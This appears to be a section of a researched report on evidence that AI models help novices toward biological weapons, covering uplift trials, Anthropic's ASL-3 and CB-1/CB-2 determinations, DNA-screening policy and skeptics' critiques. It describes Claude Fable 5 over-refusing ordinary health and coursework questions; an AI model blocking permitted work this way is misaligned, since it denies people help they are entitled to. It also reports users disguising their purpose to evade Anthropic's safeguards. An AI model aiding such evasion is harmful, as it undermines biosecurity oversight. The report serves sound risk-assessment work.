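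Real attackers could do worse than these volunteers, who did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. They could also do better, since the volunteers had only eight weeks and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic co-sponsored the trial through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which was one of the funders. The funders had no authority over the trial's design.

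### Novices at the computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds each typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some of the problems.

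The headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. This is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy itself rose by less, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

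One set of questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio wrote to measure how well someone can troubleshoot practical problems in a virology laboratory. The questions often include images, and the answers are not supposed to be available online. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1 percent on average, expert virologists 22.2 percent, and novices with AI 27.7 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

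In many cases the models did better alone than when novices used them. The novices were also overconfident in their answers, which would often lead to mistakes in a laboratory. When those with AI said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for those without AI.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed the benefit. If they are right, much of a model's help to novices is in finding and selecting the right source, as a skeptic would expect from the principle of substitution. But the task's instructions were incomplete and the models sometimes refused to help, so the result is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

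The two 2026 studies used many of the same models, including Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the AI. The mid-2025 models helped novices a lot with answering questions but, as far as anyone could measure, much less with finishing laboratory work.

### What written tests can show

AI developers rely heavily on written tests, which are cheap to repeat with every new model. In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined eight companies' biological testing and found that models had already surpassed human experts on most of the public question sets. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than the others because it tests practical knowledge that textbooks omit. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists on that test.

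Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these tests is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little danger, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because questions with fixed answers don't account for physical skill, access to equipment or the need to try again when something fails. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask.

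Developers' private tests cover more of the process, but Ho and Berg complained that the companies publish so little about them that readers have to take the results on trust. They also noted that, contrary to the charge of hype, companies have an incentive to test too little or understate the danger, because finding a model dangerous means extra safety work and delay. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but made the possibility plausible enough to justify precautions.

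In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argued from examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Like Anthropic's 2023 red-teaming, their examples lack a comparison group.

### Trained biologists with a 2026 model

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a planning trial with a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons, so the trial provides little evidence about novices. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin it.

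The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt with either model had two critical failures. In a previous trial, people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They had four days instead of three in which to use their 16 hours, which may have helped, but the difference could also be chance because averages from groups of ten are noisy.

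An average of 4.3 failures means passing about 76 percent of the 18 checks. If each check were independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.76¹⁸, or less than 1 percent. Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8 failures. At an average of 1.8, the chance would be about 15 percent on the same assumptions. Someone with a perfect document would still have to do the laboratory work, which the company describes as difficult for experts.

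MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's newer model Claude Mythos 5.1, encourages the company to run more of its evaluations with human participants and to work with third parties on new evaluations.

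## Company risk decisions and observed misuse since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, although neither its planning trial nor any other test had settled whether the model was dangerous. These security and deployment protections were stricter than those it had used for any earlier model. The period covered by Amodei's forecast began two months later.

### Decisions made in doubt

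Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, bases the protections a model needs on what the model can do. The threshold for ASL-3 protections is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must apply these protections to any model that reaches the threshold or that the company cannot show to be far enough below it.

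Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. But Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, and it reserved the right to remove the protections later.

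A company that can't rule out a danger may still think it unlikely. If Anthropic had put the chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold at 20 percent, for example, it would have had good reason to apply ASL-3 to a model that was probably safe without it. Such caution makes sense when an unnecessary filter does far less harm than a missing one. The activation of ASL-3 therefore does not confirm Amodei's forecast. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quoted the company's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional", but still wondered how a model that reaches ASL-3 differs from one that is treated as if it had.

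The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who reported weaknesses, and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Its experts thought most of the danger lay in repeated help over a long process, much as Amodei had described in 2023. The company was not trying to stop people from learning single, widely available facts.

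OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It treated the product as having "High" biological capability, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" of this. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5's thinking model. Fortune (2025) wrote that the label means the product can give novices meaningful assistance, but OpenAI had applied it as a precaution, without having established that.

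### Known weapons and novel ones

By 2026 Anthropic had split its threshold in two. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. CB-1 is much closer to what Amodei warned the Senate about.

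Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Fable has strict biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos is the same model with looser biology safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

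Anthropic worded its finding for Mythos 5.1 in two ways in its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1. In the summary, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, it wrote that this was "difficult to say with full confidence", that it had "conservatively" treated earlier models as having these capabilities, and that the test results suggested the new model "may" cross the threshold. The detailed version fits the evidence better, because the model earned its high scores working alone rather than helping a person. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.22.

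The expert red-teaming gives some reason to doubt that a novice would gain the full benefit. Reviewers found some numbers that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and others that were guesses. Users tended to catch the model's errors if they knew how to challenge it, and otherwise tended to carry them forward.

Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The model rarely produced new ideas and judged strategy poorly. However, one exercise suggested greater uplift. Biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan the defense of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists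 from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model, though the plant-disease specialists noticed a technical problem it had missed.

In its outside review, MCNAIR agreed from the public evidence that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but it thought the evidence was thin. Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. MCNAIR estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the result may understate the model's abilities. MCNAIR was most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, although Anthropic had brought in outsiders to examine other risks.

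The November model, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce its users' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below CB-2.

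### How Amodei restated the warning

In January 2026, two and a half years after the hearing, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that language models were approaching, or might already have, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. He thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. He did not claim that his forecast had definitely come true, and six months of the forecast period remained.

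The essay explains more fully why novices matter. People able to carry out a biological attack usually have years of training, a career and a lot to lose, and they seldom want to commit mass murder, while people who do want to seldom have the ability. Amodei feared that AI would remove this protection by guiding an average person through weeks or months of work, as technical support guides someone who doesn't understand computers. This argument also responds to the tacit-knowledge objection, because it covers a model's help with troubleshooting as well as the facts it can provide.

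His main evidence was that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He did not identify the measurements. The closest published figure is the 2.53 ratio from the Opus 4 planning trial, which compares scores for written plans, not chances of success. Active Site's laboratory trial, published the next month, found no such increase but could not exclude a doubling. A ratio also means little without a starting probability, since tripling a chance of 1 in 10,000 raises it to 3 in 10,000.

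Amodei wrote that these results had led Anthropic to decide that Opus 4 "needed" ASL-3, a firmer claim than the company made in May 2025. He may have meant only that the policy called for caution, but a reader would take his wording to mean that Anthropic had found the model dangerous.

He also answered the skeptics, most of whom he thought had underestimated how fast the technology was improving. Some had said in 2023 that everything was already on Google. He replied that this was never true, and that by the end of that year models were clearly adding information for some steps. The public evidence for "clearly" is weak, because the RAND and OpenAI experiments with models from 2023 found no significant benefit. He said skeptics had then "retreated" to saying that models could not help with the whole process. That describes some of them, but 1a3orn had objected to the quality of the evidence,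 and faster progress does not address that objection.

Amodei most respected an objection he had rarely heard, that the people who could use AI to help carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes more patience than most disturbed people have. He called this reluctance "very flimsy protection", since motives change and some terrorists are patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he saw a serious risk over several years and millions of potential users. He did not estimate how many people would try.

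### The request to screen DNA orders

In June 2026 Amodei joined competitors in signing an open letter that asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders, which many already do voluntarily, and to keep records that could help investigators. The other signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, and Semafor also named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized the letter.

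The signatories wrote that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on many questions, but described the erosion of knowledge barriers only as "a real possibility". The case for screening doesn't depend much on whether those barriers are eroding, because screening controls materials. It should appeal to skeptics who think materials are the main obstacle, and it would also apply to a customer who got advice from an open-weight model that no company monitors. The AI companies were asking for rules that would mostly bind others, but some DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience, also signed.

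Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in February that would require sellers to screen orders and customers. It was moving slowly in June, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since. President Trump ordered a revised federal screening policy by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year later, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A White House official said the administration was strengthening an inadequate Biden-era policy.

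### What Anthropic found its users doing

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts over biological research, and it described five cases. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that the company had found about 35 "distinct research efforts" in 30 days of activity that might be cause for concern. Some users had evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work.

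Anthropic could not establish whether any of the people in the five cases meant harm. It described them as "working scientists" but did not name their institutions or countries, so outsiders cannot investigate. One had asked for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, in this case ones that would make a virus more dangerous. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company's systems blocked the request. Scientists normally write grant applications for funders, which makes a secret private plot less likely, though a government weapons program might also fund such work. The disguises are suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude could have an innocent reason for hiding.

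These cases are poor evidence for Amodei's fear about novices because the users were already experts. The report includes the line "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but the explanation that follows is about cybersecurity.

### Why a quiet year proves little

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed a biological attack to help from AI. Amodei wrote in January that attackers had already used language models, "just not with biology". Biological attacks were rare long before chatbots. They make up 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks, by one count that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

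When attempts are rare, even a large increase in capability could go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success without AI and a 3 percent chance with it.

| Serious attempts in a year | Chance of no successful attack without AI help | Chance of no successful attack with AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98% | 94% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% |
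| 100 | 37% | 5% |

With two attempts a year, a quiet year is almost equally likely whether or not AI has tripled the chance of success. Someone who initially thought the tripling 50 percent likely should still think it 49 percent likely after a quiet year, but with 100 attempts that estimate should fall to about 12 percent. The quiet record is therefore evidence against the idea that many people are both trying and getting effective help, but it is weak evidence of what a model could do for the few who might try.

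Safeguards weaken the evidence further, because a would-be attacker may give up after Claude refuses to help, before doing anything the police would notice. But safeguards cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI said in July that its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can get for free, lacked comparable protections. Experts told the paper that moving from the computer to the laboratory is still very difficult. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, thought the worst dangers were "a ways out".

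### The skeptics of 2026

An anonymous biologist attacked Anthropic more broadly that June in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay on the writer Cremieux's blog. The US government had just ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5, and the company had taken the model down. The biologist feared that loud warnings about biology would lead to similar restrictions on useful science.

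Part of the essay is about Anthropic's competence. The biologist could not inspect the company's weapons-related tests and instead examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biological data problems the company had released. One problem was to identify the human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another gave the wrong organism as the source of a contaminated sample. The biologist found several such flaws within an hour but admitted that some of the criticisms might be mistaken.

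If the examples are right, they are embarrassing and justify asking who checks the private tests. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, because a wrong answer key usually marks correct answers as wrong, which would make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic also developed its virology tests with outside organizations, including SecureBio and Deloitte, so those tests may not have the same mistakes as a different benchmark.

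The biologist's scientific argument is stronger. Amodei expects AI to replace many slow and expensive steps in medical research, but the biologist replied that intelligence alone cannot produce a good drug, because researchers have to learn from living systems, one slow experiment at a time. This argument applies most directly to novel weapons, and it fits Anthropic's finding that its models fall short of CB-2. It applies less to known weapons, because somebody has already worked out by experiment how to make them. A novice would still need the skill and troubleshooting to get the procedures to work, which is what the laboratory trial tested.

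The essay also describes how refusals hinder researchers. The biologist wrote that Fable 5 refused questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework at its launch. Mowshowitz, who takes the risks of AI much more seriously than the biologist does, made the same complaint in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

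Anthropic does not seem to have answered the essay directly, but in August it conceded much of this last point. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred riskier work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Unless the company decided to accept much more risk, most of the original blocks must have been stopping harmless questions. Virologists and toxicologists still face restrictions, although they can apply for access to Mythos.

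### How much is still undisclosed

The complaint that Anthropic hides its evidence is much less true than it was in 2023. The company now publishes its thresholds, scoring scales, many of its scores and the number of people in its main trials. It still withholds the test questions and the models' full answers. In 2025 it declined to describe the specific threats it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. It also redacted parts of the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*.

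The biologist wanted to see the tests' inputs and the models' outputs, but releasing these for weapons-related tasks would be an information hazard. MCNAIR recommended giving the non-public data to outside assessors instead, and cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow for every major model. MCNAIR found no sign that Anthropic had arranged anything similar for Mythos 5.1.

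Outsiders also cannot tell what result would change Anthropic's decision. Mowshowitz asked how much higher the numbers would have had to be to put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold, and described the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". Anthropic set such a number for its April trial with trained biologists, but has given none for the overall CB-2 decision.
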